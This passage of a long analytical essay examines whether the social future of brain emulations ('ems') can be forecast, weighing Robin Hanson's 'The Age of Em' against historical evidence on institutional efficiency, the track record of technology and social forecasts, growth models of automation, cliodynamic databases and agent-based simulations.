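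For the comparison with climate to hold, social forecasting also needs a counterpart to physics. Physicists can work out that carbon dioxide traps heat without looking at records of past climates, and they can then check their models against many decades of measurements. In Hanson's forecast, the change in the environment is cheap copying, and the mechanism that turns it into a new social pattern is usually competition, which he expects to push ems towards the most productive arrangements. Farrell directly disputed this argument from competition.

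Hanson guessed that the two of them disagreed mainly about confidence. He had described one future in detail as the centre of a wide spread of possibilities, and claimed only that his analysis would usefully inform at least 30 per cent of situations if its key assumptions held. That may settle how sure Hanson was, but it leaves open whether competition would make the future he described the central one.

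### Whether institutions become efficient

Hanson often predicts em institutions by asking which arrangement would produce the most for its cost and assuming that competition will lead there. Farrell objected that new social arrangements evolve haltingly and in unexpected ways. Real firms do come to resemble one another to some extent, but he attributed this at least as much to politics and to people copying others like themselves as to anyone finding the efficient solution. Hanson replied by asking whether Farrell really believed that societies move away from efficient institutions as often as towards them, and whether everything economic historians think they have learned from efficiency is an illusion.

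Economic historians have good examples on both sides. When prospectors found gold in California in 1848, there was no working law about who could mine where. The economist John Umbeck studied how miners at site after site held a meeting, fixed the size of a claim, and ruled that anyone who stopped working a claim would lose it. Within a few years hundreds of camps had rules of this kind, and in 1866 Congress recognised them. The miners had quickly converged on an arrangement that let them dig instead of fight, much as Hanson would predict. It was efficient at least for the people who made the rules, but the miners drove out many of the native inhabitants, and California put a special tax on foreign miners.

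Medieval English villages are a harder case. For centuries farmers held their land in narrow strips scattered across large open fields, which wasted time and made it hard for anybody to try new methods. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey estimated in the 1970s that scattering reduced output by roughly a tenth, and argued that farmers accepted the loss as insurance, because a flood or a hailstorm would rarely ruin every strip. If she was right, an institution that looked wasteful was a sensible response to risk. Other historians disputed her explanation. The case also shows how easily explaining customs by their efficiency can become a habit, since an ingenious scholar can find a hidden benefit in almost any long-lasting custom.

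Such a benefit is harder to find in the craft guilds. For several hundred years, guilds in much of Europe limited who could practise a trade, usually shut out women and Jews, and kept prices up. The historian S. R. Epstein defended them as a way of training apprentices and spreading skills. Sheilagh Ogilvie, who studied guild records from the German state of Württemberg, concluded that guilds lasted because they benefited powerful people: masters got a protected market, and rulers got taxes, loans and political support in return for enforcing it. Württemberg's guilds kept legal powers into the nineteenth century.

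Russian serfdom is probably the clearest example, because historians can measure what happened when it ended. Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared Russian provinces before and after the emancipation of 1861. Provinces that relied on serfs had lagged behind those that relied on free labour, and after emancipation they partly caught up, with higher farm productivity, more industry and better-fed peasants. But the reform also strengthened another inefficient institution, the village commune, by putting much of the land under its control. Productivity grew more slowly where communes periodically redistributed land among households.

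Cases like these changed the mind of Douglass North, an economic historian closely associated with the idea that institutions are generally efficient. In the early 1970s he explained the rise of Western Europe by the growth of efficient property rights. By 1981 he had given up the idea, because rulers often benefit from rules that keep their countries poor.

In answer to Hanson's challenge, societies do therefore tend towards efficiency, but at very different speeds. The change took a few years in the goldfields, where nobody had an established privilege to defend and the men who chose a rule had to live with it. It took centuries where those who gained from a bad rule could also enforce it, and even then it often required a lost war or an invading army. For ems, this suggests trusting the efficiency premise most where a single employer can adopt an arrangement and keep the profit, such as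 restarting a rested surgeon or copying a whole team that already works well together. The premise is much weaker for arrangements that need a court, a legislature or the owners of the hardware to give something up, such as Hanson's forecast that clans will be legally liable as units.

Prediction markets offer a small test of whether efficient institutions spread quickly. In these markets, people bet on future events, and the prices show how likely the bettors think those events are. Hanson invented the technique and has promoted it for decades, with what Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book at Slate Star Codex, describes as varying success. Hanson's book spends several pages on ems who use such markets to make decisions. If efficient institutions spread quickly among people, and prediction markets are as useful as Hanson believes, most large firms should already be using them to make decisions,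 but most don't. Competition among ems might be much harsher than among today's firms, and so might spread the markets faster, but that would be a new claim with little historical support.

### The record of technology forecasts

Besides his theoretical case, Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that people have often forecast the distant future successfully, and he cites several examples. The oldest is a list of 28 predictions for the following century that the engineer John Watkins published in 1900. Hanson thinks Watkins did a good job on many basic features of society, but Alexander judged only eight of the predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw worldwide telephone service and cameras that would send pictures around the world. He also predicted peas as large as beets, the disappearance of insects, and the loss of the letters C, X and Q from English because they were inefficient.

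As Alexander noticed, the last of these rests on the same reasoning as many of Hanson's forecasts. Three letters that duplicate the sounds of others are a waste, but nobody can profit by being the first to drop them. Watkins was mostly right when he predicted that people would have machines slightly beyond the technology of his day. He was worse at predicting how they would live. He expected cities with no surface traffic, and suburbs so dominant that building in city blocks would be illegal. This score is one reader's judgement, made without fixed rules, and a more generous reader might have reached ten or twelve. Even that would be a poor score for an example that Hanson chose because he thought it a success.

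Researchers have scored Hanson's second example more carefully. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports how eight experts rated every forecast on a scale from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (they couldn't imagine what the forecasters had been thinking). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. The ratings were very good for business computers and direct satellite broadcasting and very bad for human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

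About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The figure was about 80 per cent in computers and communication, and 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight fields. Hanson's book gives 80 per cent for computing and 50 per cent for other technology, but 50 per cent was the best result outside computing, not the typical one. The forecasters had expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the claims that these innovations would arrive before 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concluded that they were hugely overconfident, although he noted that many of the forecasts were ambiguously worded.

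The largest collection that Hanson cites contains about a thousand technology forecasts, which he credits to Steven Charbonneau and others. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the study behind it, which the US Department of Defense received in 2012. Analysts at a consultancy called the Tauri Group took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could check 1,055 against later events. Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than a random guess, and extrapolation from numerical trends did best. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than medium- and long-range ones, but Hanson points out that even those made 10 to 25 years ahead beat chance.

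*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports a smaller study of about 300 forecasts, which members of the same team carried out in 2011. The study examined nine features of each forecast, including its method, its subject and the maturity of the technology. Only the method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen at all, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

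This matters for Hanson's use of the evidence because he is using expert judgment to predict whether certain arrangements will appear, and has no trend in em society to extend. Computing probably stands out in these studies for the same reason numerical methods do. Engineers had been recording the speed and price of chips for decades, and both had improved steadily. Forecasters in 1967 had no comparable data on how long people could hibernate.

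Hanson also cites Xanadu, an early hypertext project he worked on from 1984 to 1993. He says its members correctly anticipated many key features of the World Wide Web. That may well be true, but nobody recorded and scored all their predictions, so we can't compare the hits with the misses. Even a perfect score would mostly be evidence of how well they understood a technology they were trying to build.

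### The record of forecasts about societies

None of the technology studies shows whether anyone can predict groups, ranks or laws. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, comes closer because she included forecasts about population and the economy. She took forecasts of events at least ten years ahead from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. She counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 forecasts (35 per cent) succeeded.

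| Subject | Forecasts checked | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 56 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |

Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time, so the economic forecasts did no better than guessing. She nevertheless reported that every method she studied beat a guess. Her figures support this for trends, models and scenarios, which succeeded between 31 and 49 per cent of the time, but forecasts from expert panels succeeded only 17 per cent of the time. She counted these as better than guessing because the shortfall was not statistically significant, which shows only that they might not have been worse. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, so they are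 weak evidence about experts in general.

She also found that accuracy didn't fall as forecasts looked further ahead. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36 per cent of the time, and ten-year forecasts 34 per cent. But the allowed margin of error grew with the period. A ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count as a success, and a thirty-year forecast could miss by nine, so similar success rates mean that the longer forecasts typically missed by more years.

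Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the work, was also unconvinced by the comparison with random guesses. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* argues that old forecasts are hard to learn from, because forecasters seldom gave probabilities and often wrote too vaguely to be scored. One forecast from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear which machines would count. Old forecasts also usually lack a simple rival to compare them with. Extending the last decade's population growth, for example, would also have beaten a random guess, and it requires no understanding of families or migration.

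A more recent experiment, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (The Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), asked teams of social scientists to forecast twelve measures of American opinion and feeling, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party, and bias about race and about gender and careers. Each team received 39 months of past data and predicted every month from May 2020 to April 2021. The organisers compared these forecasts with three simple models: the average of past values, a random walk (which starts from the latest value and adds random changes like those of the past), and a straight line through past data. They also asked 802 members of the public to make the same forecasts.

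In the first round, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. Of the twelve measures, the social scientists beat all three simple models on only one, openly stated bias about gender and careers, and they beat the public on only four. Six months later the organisers supplied new data, and 120 teams made 546 forecasts. This time the scientists beat all three models on five measures, but they did significantly worse than the straight line on polarisation. Teams did better if they had published on the subject, came from several disciplines, based their forecasts on past data and kept their models simple.

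The forecast period fell in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when prediction was unusually difficult. But the teams had to look only twelve months ahead, in a society they lived in, with years of data on the exact quantity they were forecasting. These results cast doubt on the cultural part of *The Age of Em*, which predicts, without any data on ems, how religious they would be. The results have less bearing on Hanson's predictions about institutions, because a monthly measure of mood or bias can change a lot while firms, families and courts stay the same.

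For institutions, the most useful evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His best-known study, published in 2005, found that specialists in politics had trouble outdoing experts from other fields, and even simple extrapolation, when they forecast events one to five years ahead. The study had almost no data on longer periods, so it didn't show that all forecasts fail beyond five years, as people often claim. Nor did it show that experts do no better than chance, another claim it is often cited for. Tetlock had also asked some of his experts about events up to 25 years away, and by 2022 researchers could score their answers.

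*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of forecasts that small groups made in 1988 and 1997. In both years, the groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chances of 40 possible changes to national borders, including secessions. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, but not so slowly that predicting no change would always be right. Over 25 years, change occurred in 12 per cent of the nuclear cases and 23 per cent of the border cases.

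Each forecast received a Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. Raising the alarm more often can't alone explain the specialists' better score, because when they called something more likely than not, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-specialists. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with each extra year as on nuclear weapons.

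Even on borders, though, both groups did better than a rule that gave every case the true average rate of change, a figure nobody could have known in 1997. An attentive reader of the news could evidently tell which borders were fragile. This modestly supports Hanson's side, because borders are part of the world's lasting structure and some forecasts reached 25 years ahead. It also fits Gellner's view fairly well, since the forecasters knew where change was possible but were much less sure which changes would come.

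The samples were very small, with 13 people in 1988 (four of them nuclear specialists) and 34 in 1997 (11 of them specialists). Tetlock and colleagues admit that they made good scores more likely by asking easy questions about a placid period. They also show how much a score can depend on luck. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent on average, while the others put it at 13 per cent. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened, they would have scored worse with the same knowledge and reasoning. A climate scientist can average over thousands of days, but history happens only once, so it is hard to tell a good forecast of the social climate from a lucky one.

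Every forecast in these studies also concerned a human world in which states, families and firms continued to exist. Forecasters had to predict which borders would move, but they could assume that there would still be countries. A forecaster of em society can't take the survival of such basic institutions for granted.

The time spans may not carry over either. The typical em in Hanson's scenario runs at a thousand times human speed, so it would live through 25 years, the longest period that Tetlock and colleagues could score, in about nine days. Whether that matters depends on what causes institutions to change. Building power stations and waiting for human governments to decide would still take calendar time, but ems would develop ideas, bargain and quarrel at their own speed. Tetlock and colleagues give the standard formula for cumulative risk, in which an event with a chance f of happening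 each year has a chance 1 − (1 − f)^T of happening at least once in T years. Suppose an em institution has a 1 per cent chance of collapse each year. If those are calendar years, it has a 99 per cent chance of lasting through the first one. If they are years as ems experience them, a thousand of them pass in that calendar year, and its chance of lasting through it is about one in 23,000.

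## Scenarios, economic models and simulations as forecasting methods

No records exist of how often em institutions collapse, what ems earn or how large their groups grow, so forecasters have to estimate these figures in other ways. People have tried working out scenarios from established theory, solving economic models, fitting statistics to databases of past societies, and simulating many agents on a computer.

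### A scenario worked out from theory

*The Age of Em* is the most thorough attempt at the theoretical approach. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson told Fitch that he works much as an economic historian does, using theory to fill the gaps between facts, but with fewer facts. He starts by fixing one technology, brain emulation, and then adds simplifying assumptions. Supply and demand operate with little regulation, nobody can modify ems much, and the new era has reached an equilibrium, which he describes without covering the transition. He then applies simple, widely accepted results from physics and electrical engineering, then from economics and business, and finally from sociology and psychology, which have more data and less theory. If he doesn't know why a practice exists, he assumes that it will continue. For example, theories differ about why people swear, so he expects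 ems to swear too.

Hanson's forecasts about speed show how he uses a result from one field as an input to the next. Adding processors to a parallel program makes it run faster, so anyone who pays for more hardware can have a faster em. Hanson then asks which ems would be worth the extra cost. His answer includes managers, who could keep in touch with more subordinates if they ran faster. Differences in speed also affect politics. If every em had one vote, anybody could win an election by running a great many slow, cheap copies, so Hanson thinks votes weighted by speed might work better. Culture is affected too. A slow em could speed up, visit a fast group and hear its new music, but by the time the em had told its friends, the fast group would be listening to something else.

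Hanson compares the result with foraging, farming and industrial life. In his account, farming societies used religion and pressure to conform to make people behave in ways foragers would have disliked. The threats behind that pressure worked on poor people, and as industry made people richer, they drifted back towards forager values. If em wages fall to near subsistence, the threats should work again, so he expects ems to hold values closer to those of farmers. This argument needs both the wage forecast and the theory about wealth and values to be right. If someone gave the first an 80 per cent chance and the second a 50 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, the chance that both are right would be 40 per cent.

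The gains from farming spread more widely than those from the arrival of humans, and the gains from industry spread more widely still. Hanson expects the descendants of very few people to dominate em society, and he acknowledges that this would reverse the trend.

### The cost of detail

In his reply to Farrell, Hanson puts the chance that his analysis will be useful at 30 per cent or more if his key assumptions hold, and at 10 per cent or more overall. If the analysis were useful only when they held, these minimum figures would imply about a one in three chance that the assumptions hold. One of them, that ems arrive before other cheap human-level AI, now looks much less likely than it did in 2016. Someone who gives all the assumptions together a one in twenty chance of holding would have to lower the overall figure to 1.5 per cent, unless the analysis also helps with bots.

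The chance that every detail is right is far smaller. Fitch reports that Hanson put it below one in a thousand. The book makes hundreds of claims, and the chance that all of them are true falls quickly as their number grows. If ten independent claims each have a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent. With 66 independent claims, it is below one in a thousand even at 90 per cent each.

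People often judge a scenario more likely when details are added to it, although added details can't make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters at a conference how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. On average, the forecasters rated the invasion and suspension together about three times as likely as the suspension alone.

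Hanson told Fitch that he worried about persuading readers unfairly in this way. His defence is that he almost never combines several details to derive another, so a reader can reject some of them and keep the rest of the book. For that reader, the number of claims likely to be right matters more than the chance that every claim is right. If ten claims each have a 70 per cent chance of coming true, seven should come true on average, whether or not the claims are independent.

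But if the claims share a premise, they tend to succeed or fail together. The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that the entire analysis depends on which people get emulated. If employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, he thought at least 90 per cent of the details would be wrong. Suppose Hanson has an even chance of being right about who gets copied, and each of ten details is 90 per cent likely if he is right and 10 per cent likely if he is wrong. The number of correct details will average five, but it will usually be around nine or around one. All ten would be right about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about one time in a thousand if the details were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of being right.

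In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson replied that he couldn't see how most details of his forecasts depended on personality. His examples included traffic congestion limiting the size of cities, delays in virtual reality depending on the speed of minds, and employers saving on training by teaching a few ems and copying them. He is probably right about these, since congestion slows robot-like and spontaneous people alike. Caplan's objection is stronger against the forecasts about religion, marriage and trust.

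Hanson also suggested that critics score the book by imagining the same task given to a large sample of tenured social scientists, then ranking him among them on two counts: how well his forecasts agree with standard theory, given his assumptions, and how many forecasts he makes. Caplan put him at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th, or even the 99.9th, for quantity. Experts could carry out this test today, but it would show only whether Hanson applied the theories correctly, not whether they hold for ems.

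The political scientist Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, called this a large wager that much of social science is as universal as physics. He also showed that the book can be faulted before any ems exist. He thought Hanson had neglected standard reasons why bargaining fails and groups go to war. Ems who care about status, loyalty to their clans and control of their own minds would have hard-to-divide things to fight over, yet the book's longest discussion of war is two and a half pages long. Wars could also bring central authorities to power, and the forecast would then need an account of the state. If Musgrave is right, Hanson left out a result that his own method should have included and that would change its conclusions.

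### Dated stories and sets of scenarios

Hanson places his era only within the next century or so. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, gives dates for a transition. It describes, often month by month, how AI might automate AI research during 2027, and then splits into two endings. Readers could begin checking it against events within months. But since each event in the story leads to the next, one early delay would push back everything after it. The lead authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the main developments, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and they thought the story was more likely to be too fast than too slow.

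Other planners write several scenarios at once. Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell made this method well known in the early 1970s. Before the 1973 oil crisis, they described a future in which producing countries sharply raised the price of oil, and others in which supplies stayed stable. They cared more about getting managers to look for decisions that would work tolerably in every scenario than about giving odds.

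For ems, a planner might start with two uncertainties: whether anyone can restrict copying, and who owns the hardware. Together they give four societies.

| | A few outside owners hold the hardware | Clans own their hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying is free** | Pay is near subsistence and profits go to the owners | Pay is near subsistence, but clans also live on their capital |
| **Copying is restricted** | Scarce ems can bargain for more, though the owners can switch them off | Clans resemble guilds with a protected market |

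Strong laws against stealing stored ems would be useful in all four scenarios. A cap on hardware rents would matter much more in the left-hand column. The set fails if the future matches none of the four, for example because bots do nearly all the work. If the planner gives no probabilities, none of the four outcomes can prove the set wrong, and the planner can't use it to decide which society to expect.

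### What growth models assume

Economic models describe far less of a society than a scenario does, but they make every assumption explicit. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts with two premises. Computers eventually become able to do every kind of work at some finite cost in computation, and the supply of computation grows without limit. The amount done of one kind of work, ω, is then

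X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

Here L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to that work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. Restrepo also assumes a competitive equilibrium, in which compute and labour go wherever they add most to output and each earns the value of what it adds.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, while live entertainment is probably supplementary. He then proves that compute eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, even the part humans do relatively best. The supply of human labour is fixed, so any bottleneck left entirely to humans would hold back the rest of the economy. It therefore becomes worthwhile to assign compute to that work too, and from then on an hour of labour is worth only the compute it saves.

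Suppose that replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes five units of compute, each of which could otherwise produce $4 of output. The accountant then earns $20 an hour, however large the economy grows. The figures below are for an economy with ten hours of accountants' work available.

| Units of compute | Total output | Hourly wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $600 | $20 | 33% |
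| 1,000 | $4,200 | $20 | 5% |
| 10,000 | $40,200 | $20 | 0.5% |

Replacing an em would take roughly as much compute as the em uses, so the same reasoning would put its pay close to subsistence.

The model can't be used to check Hanson's doubling times, because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. If compute grows at a rate g, and AI also does scientific research, output grows at g(1 + 1/β), where β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge advances. With β at 2 and compute growing by 20 per cent a year, output grows by 30 per cent. But in an em economy, the workers would build the computers they run on, and a forecaster would want to predict how fast compute grows.

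The model also contains very little social structure. Most income ends up with the owners of compute, but the equations would be the same if ten firms owned all of it or if every citizen held an equal share. Restrepo raises the question of ownership and suggests redistributing the income or treating compute as a public resource. His proof that total wages can't fall below their earlier level also relies on property rights. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, which assumes that others would respect the zone's borders. Restrepo adds that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources, such as land.

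Other economists have changed one assumption at a time and reached different conclusions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) treats physical work as much harder to automate than mental work. Labour's share of income still falls to zero if the compute needed for physical work is finite and the supply of compute keeps growing, though this takes about a century in one worked example. If no amount of compute can do the work, or the supply of compute stops growing, labour permanently keeps a positive share.

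*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the lasting bottleneck is checking the work of AI agents. If firms deploy agents faster than people can verify their work, some of the apparent output is worthless and damages the economy's capital, so humans remain necessary. In an em society, this conclusion would depend on whether ems count as people. A clan of ems copied from a careful human auditor could probably verify work as well as the original and cost only its hardware. If so, copying would remove the bottleneck.

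Even the direction of a result can depend on one number. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), that number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily employers replace labour with AI when their relative cost changes. An expansion of AI lowers labour's share of income if σ is above 1, but it still raises wages if σ is below 1/α, where α is the weight of ordinary capital in production (not Restrepo's α). If α is a third, the expansion raises wages but lowers labour's share when σ is between 1 and 3, and lowers both when σ is above 3.

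In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) used data from twelve industrialised countries to estimate the labour share of income that maximises wages. They concluded that labour's actual share is above that level in all twelve, so further automation should raise pay. They attribute 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share. In their theory, the wage-maximising share depends on the amount of capital per worker. Adding machines in those countries did not create more workers, but in an em economy each new computer could run another worker, so the estimates would not carry over.

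When the right parameter values are unknown, a modeller can try many. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) runs a model of this kind across a range of settings and uses machine learning to find patterns in the results. In the model, labour's share of income is sensitive to the ratio of capital to labour, and wages generally rise with the stock of knowledge. A forecaster of em society could use the same technique to find which unknowns matter most, even if none of them can be measured.

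Some growth models also make predictions that economists can test during a transition. Restrepo shows that if compute is the scarce factor, automation proceeds gradually and wages in each occupation change smoothly. If algorithms are the scarce factor, firms automate a task as soon as somebody works out how, and wages can rise or fall suddenly. Payroll data could distinguish between these cases, but could not show whether competition would survive once most workers were software, because the model assumes competition in both cases.

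### Databases of past societies

Statistical historians begin with the historical record and look for regularities. In cliodynamics, the field Turchin founded and named, researchers express theories of historical change as mathematical models and test them on data from many societies. Turchin points out in *Toward Cliodynamics* (2011) that the predictions they test can be about the past, provided that the researcher did not use the outcome to build the model.

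Much of this work uses Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) chose three places in each of ten world regions. They recorded every identifiable political unit that had occupied these places, at 100-year intervals from the start of agriculture to the modern period, which gave them 414 societies. They coded 51 variables for each society and combined them into nine characteristics, such as population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the societies. A single combination accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and all nine characteristics contributed about equally to it.

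They also tested whether the pattern held across regions. They set aside all the societies of one region, fitted their models to the rest, and predicted each of the nine characteristics of the excluded societies from the other eight characteristics. On their measure of accuracy, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America but only 0.08 for Southeast Asia.

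The single dimension hides much about how societies grow and differ. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, point out that a single component can account for 98 per cent of the variation among points on a wavy line without showing the wave. In the second component of the Seshat data, they found that societies tended to grow in size, then develop their writing, money and record-keeping, and then grow in size again. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, filled in missing data by a different method, and the first component's share of the variation fell to 68 per cent. They also found two broad types of society, and some societies of different types had similar complexity scores.

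Missing data have caused worse problems. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, describe a 2019 *Nature* paper that used Seshat to argue that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. Other researchers showed that most of the relevant entries were blank and that the team had treated the blanks as evidence of absence. When they used only the observed data, the result reversed, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021. Of the 127 works Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed, 30 per cent engage with Seshat, so one coding decision can affect many apparently separate findings.

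Recent work comes closer to what Hanson meant by a social climate. Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, took 25 regional histories between 3800 BC and AD 1800 and fitted the equation

dx = F(x) dt + √(2D(x)) dW

Here x is the state of a society, measured by its size and its capacity to process information. F is the average direction of change from that state, D is the amount of random variation, and dW is the random shock. The average direction was towards larger and better-informed societies. When Bae and colleagues simulated a thousand possible histories of the area around Rome, starting in 700 BC, most moved that way but spread widely. The method produces a distribution of futures and can show when a real history is unusual. To use it for ems, a forecaster would need to know how cheap copying changes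 F and D, which these histories don't show.

The same gap affects all work of this kind. Principal component analysis works on differences between cases, so a feature that every case shares has no effect on the result. In all 414 societies, workers took years to raise, had one body each and died. No analysis of Seshat can show what those facts contribute to hierarchy or money, because the data include no society without them. *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022) notes that the sample also consists largely of relatively complex, settled societies, so it doesn't cover the full range of human societies either.

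A forecaster therefore has to ask why the characteristics go together. Large states may have needed writing because officials could not remember enough or be in two places at once. If so, copies who share memories and training might run a large organisation with fewer records and layers of management. If large states instead needed writing and hierarchy to collect taxes from unwilling people, the pattern is more likely to survive. Forecasters can find the question in Seshat's data, but ethnographers or experimenters would have to test which explanation is right.

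In an essay replying to a biologist friend, Turchin makes a general case for predicting collectives that does not depend on any one database. He argues that nobody can say who will commit suicide tomorrow, but that the number of Americans who will do so in a year is predictable with a small margin of error. He also thinks individuals are more predictable than they like to believe, because most of daily life is cooperation and people avoid erratic partners. He sees mathematical chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones, as the main limit on long-range prediction.

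Cliodynamicists often compare societies to gases, whose pressure is predictable although the path of each molecule is not. *Fireside Friday* (2021), a critical blog post, explains that this relies on the molecules' randomness cancelling out in a large enough sample. The randomness cancels only if the molecules move more or less independently, and copies of one person might not act independently. Suppose a billion ems each choose between two options with even odds. If they choose independently, the share taking the first option will typically differ from half by about 0.0016 percentage points. If they belong to a thousand clans of equal size, and the members of each clan all make the same choice, the typical difference is 1.6 percentage points. A society dominated by a few large clans would be even less predictable by this method. But a forecaster could ask one member of each clan what it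 would do, which might be far more informative than any survey of humans.

### Simulated societies

Agent-based models specify how individuals behave and compute the social pattern that results. The best-known early example is Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). Its agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, where sugar grows in two heaps. At each step, an agent looks a few squares in each direction, moves to the free square with the most sugar, collects it and uses some up. Agents differ in how far they can see and how much sugar they need, and any that run out die. After a while, a few agents hold a great deal of sugar and most hold little, though no rule specifies an unequal distribution.

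The result shows that these rules can produce unequal wealth, but many other rules would too, so it doesn't show that these ones explain inequality in any particular society. To choose between them, modellers calibrate, which means adjusting the rules until the output matches observations. Axtell, Epstein and several archaeologists tried this with the Long House Valley in Arizona, where farming families lived until about AD 1300. They gave simulated households the harvests that the reconstructed climate would have allowed, and compared the number of households with the remains of real houses. The simulated population rose and fell much like the real one, but some households stayed after the real families had left. The valley could apparently have supported them, which suggests that people had other reasons to leave. Marco Janssen later repeated the work and found that the match came mainly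 from the estimates of how many people the land could feed, and much less from the rules for household behaviour.

No em society exists to check a model against, so a modeller would have to guess such things as how willing ems are to copy themselves, how loyal copies remain to one another, and how many resist deletion. Ten such unknowns with three plausible values each give 59,049 different societies. Simulating them all would still be informative, because some of the guesses may not matter. Suppose that 999 of a thousand ems refuse to be copied, and the copies of the remaining one double every week. After ten weeks there are 1,024 of them, more than all the other ems combined. The number of ems willing to be copied therefore changes when copies become the majority by a few weeks, but hardly affects the outcome. But if an authority finds and deletes half the copies every week, their number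 never grows. A modeller who knew nothing else about ems would therefore have reason to study enforcement before psychology.

Language models now let researchers replace hand-written rules with agents that can read, talk and plan. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 of them in a simulated village and gave one the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agents passed on invitations, and five came at the right time. In a later study, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent to imitate each person. The agents reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the same people reproduced their own two weeks later. Turchin cites a similar model, Centaur, which can simulate human behaviour in psychological experiments, as evidence that people are predictable.

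The researchers could check these agents by questioning the people they imitated, but nobody can do this for an agent playing an em that has just learned it is one of a thousand copies and will be deleted that night. Its answer would come from human writing, including science fiction about copies, by people who have never been in that position. Running a thousand of these agents would not help much. If they all use the same language model, they share its mistakes, so their agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right.

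Calibration is much easier for bots, because an experimenter can observe a small society of them directly by putting a group of language-model agents to work. But a few dozen agents in a test may not behave like the much larger groups that companies employ.

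## Wages and population when workers can be copied

Many forecasts about em society start from the prediction that if anybody can copy a good worker, wages will fall until they just cover the cost of the hardware. Hanson derived this in his 1994 essay, using a contract lawyer as his example. Suppose she is already an em who doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her, and somebody offers to pay for a second copy of her. The original would keep her job, spouse and paintings, so the copy would start with little except her skills.

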